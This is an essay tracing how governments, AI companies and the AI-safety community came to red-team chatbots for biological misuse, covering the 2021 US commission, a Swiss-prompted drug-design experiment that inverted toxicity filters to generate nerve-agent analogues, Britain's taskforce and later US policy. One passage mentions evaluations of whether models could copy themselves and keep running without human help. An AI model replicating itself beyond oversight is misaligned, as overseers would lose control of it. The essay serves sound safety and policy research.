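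These reports are good evidence that the safety community had people close to policymakers, but weaker evidence that it drove the testing of chatbots for biological misuse. If the fellows had been able to start such testing at an agency, some sign of it might have appeared at DHS or the Defense Department before October 2023. Whatever influence the network had seems to have been greater at the White House than in the biodefense agencies.

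### Whether the safety community persuaded the companies

This claim has the least direct evidence. No company has published the discussions that led it to test for biological misuse, and companies have ordinary business reasons to run such tests. An attack that used ChatGPT would be a disaster for OpenAI, whether or not its managers worried about AI in general. OpenAI's experts also looked at law, education and other subjects that have little to do with catastrophe.

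The safety community had close ties to the AI companies. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, had run a team at OpenAI before he co-founded the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluation group, ARC Evals, tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, but it tested whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help, not whether it could give dangerous biological advice. For biology, the companies turned to virologists, chemists and biosecurity consultants.

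The claim that the safety community drove developers to test their chatbots is hard even to state in the case of Anthropic, which *Fox News* describes as having ties to effective altruism. If some of the people who decided to test Claude already belonged to the safety community, nobody outside the company had to persuade them. It is more useful to ask whether Anthropic would have tested as early with different staff and investors.

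Comparing companies could help show whether AI developers and the safety community drove the practice. Callahan found that only some developers had hired biologists and chemists for their tests. If most of those developers had close ties to the safety community and the others did not, that would support the claim, but she did not name the companies.

### The 2021 commission

The US government was warned about AI and biological weapons well before ChatGPT. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, listed biotechnology as one of five threats in its 2021 final report. According to the commission's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, AI might make it possible to engineer a pathogen for lethality or to target people with a particular genetic profile.

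The commission mostly had rival states in mind, especially China. It recommended that the government broaden the National Biodefense Strategy and warn people about foreign companies that collect genetic data. It did not recommend testing AI models on biology.

The commission came close to proposing tests of AI models for biological misuse, though. In the section before the one on biotechnology, it called for dedicated red teams to attack AI systems and find their flaws, and suggested that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies share this scarce expertise. Those red teams would have protected the government's own AI from hackers. Nobody on the commission seems to have proposed that they also ask a model about pathogens, perhaps because the language models of the time could provide little useful information about them.

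The commission is evidence that concern about AI and biology could arise inside government. But more than two years passed between the report and the order, which suggests that concern alone was not enough to start testing.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also had some ties to the safety community. Its *Final Report* names Matheny as one of 15 members. He had also run IARPA and founded CSET, according to a biography from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. *Fox News* reported that in 2017 he told an effective altruism forum that there was "low-hanging fruit" for the movement in government jobs. Three organizations that work on AI risk, GCRI, the Future of Life Institute and CHAI, also sent the commission their views in September 2020, in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*.

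But Matheny held one of the commission's 15 seats, and anyone could respond to its request for comments. His career makes it hard to separate the people involved into government and the safety community. He had been a senior intelligence official for years, so his concern about biological weapons may have come as much from that work as from effective altruism.

### The drug-design experiment

A much clearer case of testing that didn't involve chatbot makers began in Switzerland. Since 2014 the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, has helped run a series of conferences on how new science might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. The organizers invite scientists from universities and companies and ask them what harm their research could do.

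In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, received an invitation to speak about the misuse of AI in drug discovery. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a colleague, Fabio Urbina, came up with an experiment for the talk, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

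Drug designers normally use toxicity data to steer their software away from harmful molecules. Ekins and Urbina had the software look for toxic ones instead. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) describes how it produced thousands of structures similar to a known nerve agent and predicted that many would be even more toxic. The known agent was also among the results, which suggested that the software was searching in the right area.

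The experiment produced only predictions. Brackmann and colleagues, most of whom worked at Spiez, pointed out that any of the predicted molecules would still be a chemical weapon under the treaty if someone used it as one, and that an attacker would find established weapons easier to make than a new one. They thought the experiment was a wake-up call but wanted people to see it in that context.

Governments helped at several stages. A Swiss government laboratory prompted the question, and one of its staff, Cédric Invernizzi, co-authored the paper. Two US National Institutes of Health grants also supported the work, according to *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). The grants were probably not for a study of chemical weapons, since the idea came from the conference. By 2024 the company had won more than 20 grants worth about $21.2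 million, according to *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024), presented at a seminar that DHS's cybersecurity agency hosted.

Ekins presented the experiment in 2021, at least a year before OpenAI's experts finished testing GPT-4. It originated in arms control, and no chatbot developer commissioned it. It shows that a government body could get a specialist to test an AI model for misuse just by asking the right question.

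Ekins and Urbina's work is weaker evidence that an agency would soon have tested chatbots. They examined chemicals, not pathogens, with a design tool they already understood. US agencies did not visibly follow their example. The DHS seminar took place in July 2024, more than two months after the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office finished its report on AI and such weapons. A test of chatbots would have required someone to notice that a general product for writing and conversation also contained a lot of knowledge about biology.

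### Britain's taskforce

Britain is the best comparison for the United States because its government decided early to build its own testing team. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models, according to Computer Weekly. Ian Hogarth, who took charge in June, found that the responsible department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, a doctoral student who had paused his degree.

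By 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had a team with more than 50 years of such experience combined. Some members came from DeepMind and Microsoft, and others from three organizations in the safety community: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The taskforce's advisory board included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, as well as the head of the British signals intelligence agency and two other national security officials. The companies had promised the taskforce access to their models.

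The taskforce also recruited partners that had already worked with developers, including ARC Evals and RAND. At RAND, it planned to work with Alstott and with Christopher Mouton, the chatbot study's lead author. A later list in *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, from the trade association techUK, includes Gryphon, so Britain was probably the unnamed "G7 government" on Gryphon's slide of 24 October 2023.

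It is less clear when Britain began testing for biological misuse. On 30 October, the day Biden signed the order, Hogarth reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that the taskforce had 11 partners, including some in biosecurity. In early November, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. On 5 February 2024, Hogarth wrote in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that tests of unreleased models had begun and that chemical and biological misuse would be one focus. The biological work probably started between October and February, though some may still have been in preparation.

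Even on the later date, Britain was five months ahead of the first US government project on chatbots and biology with a named developer, which OpenAI and Los Alamos announced in July 2024. The real gap may have been smaller, because an unnamed US client had hired Gryphon by October 2023.

The British case shows that a government could move quickly once its leaders decided to. With money, senior support and a few hires, Britain set up a testing team in months. This weakens the idea that slow budgets or a shortage of AI experts made the same thing impossible in Washington, although the British team was new and did not have to agree on its plans with several older biodefense programs.

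Britain's taskforce began testing after OpenAI and Anthropic, hired from AI companies and safety organizations, and worked with the same contractor that Anthropic had used, so Britain did not invent the practice independently. Geoffrey Irving, who became one of the taskforce's research directors in early 2024, had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. The taskforce had an intelligence chief on its board, but without these hires it would have had almost nobody who could test a model.

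Ministers, not the safety community, provided the money and authority, and officials secured access to models that most outside researchers could not get. Some people supported testing even though they had little patience with the community's warnings. Yann LeCun of Meta, for example, welcomed the institute because he thought the field was "rife with wild speculations and methodologically dubious studies".

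### How long others might have taken

Any estimate of the delay without the developers' tests is a judgment. The delay should be counted from about March 2023, when GPT-4 became public. Casagrande thought tests a year before his firm's study would probably have found little risk, so an earlier start might not have changed much.

The claim that nobody else would have tested chatbots for years depends on how likely other groups were to do so. Suppose academics, think tanks, the British government and a US agency each had the same independent chance p of publishing a first test in any year. The chance that none would do so within two years is (1 − p)^8, which is more than half only if p is below about 8 percent. That seems too low for a test that needed only a chatbot subscription and someone who knew biology.

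But the four groups were not really independent. If the same few people and funders were behind all of them, they were closer to a single group, and the chance of no test in two years is (1 − p)^2, which is more than half whenever p is below about 29 percent. The claim is therefore implausible if only the developers are missing, but much more plausible if the safety community is missing too.

Without the developers' tests, someone else would probably have published a test of a chatbot three to twelve months after March 2023. The lower estimate is based on the exercise in Esvelt's MIT class, which appeared in June and used public chatbots. The upper estimate allows for the possibility that OpenAI's account of GPT-4 inspired both that exercise and RAND's study. Matheny had commented on a draft of the account, so RAND at least was already familiar with the subject.

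Government testing would have taken longer to recover. The first US testing would probably have started six months to two years after it actually did in 2024, with a one-year delay most likely. A shorter delay is plausible because senators were already writing bills on AI and biological weapons, Britain had announced its taskforce, and any agency could have repeated the MIT exercise. But officials would have had no company results to react to and no established way to get access to unreleased models. An agency that first became concerned in 2024 might have had to wait until October 2025 for new money.

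The change of president could have made the delay even longer. Some of these dates fall after January 2025, when Trump revoked the order and the White House began to lose its biosecurity staff, so few people would have been left to argue for a program that did not yet exist.

If the safety community's people and money had also been missing, US government testing might have started two to four years later. RAND's work might also have come later, and Britain would have found it much harder to staff its taskforce. Someone would still have asked eventually whether chatbots could be misused for biological harm, as the Spiez organizers did about the misuse of drug design.

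Biological risks could also have gone unnoticed longer than other dangers. When a model becomes good at hacking, companies find break-ins on their networks, but people learn that a chatbot's virology advice has improved only by asking it for advice.

### After the order's revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for requiring developers to report red-team results. Developers kept testing, which suggests the practice had not depended on the order. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI determined that its models were close to its own "high" level of biological capability, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* reported in August 2026. The company briefed the administration and hosted more than 50 government experts in San Francisco that July.

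The Commerce Department had also agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every leading company or require the government to publish its results. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much biological testing the department did in 2025 and 2026, and the lack of published results is only weak evidence that it stopped.

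The government lost many of the people who would have used the results. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, three former officials told the *Inquirer*. The team shrank rapidly under Trump, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biological security. The administration also closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and broke up parts of DHS and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats. A White House official did not address the staffing changes but said the commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing".

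Trump's Executive Order 14292 renewed an older requirement that federally funded researchers buy DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. He wanted a revised screening policy by August 2025, but a year later the administration had not published it.

Federal interest in testing models revived in 2026 because of hacking. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine new models before they share them with other trusted partners. The review is voluntary, and officials are to use classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models it covers. A model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking might therefore not qualify. The agencies that the Congressional Research Service lists for this task specialize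 in defense, intelligence, technology and cybersecurity.

Outside government, tests of whether people do better with a chatbot have become standard evidence. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* cited controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had access to a leading model. RAND had found no such advantage with the chatbots of 2023. In August 2026, the *Inquirer* described new signs of official interest in the risk, including a White House initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official.
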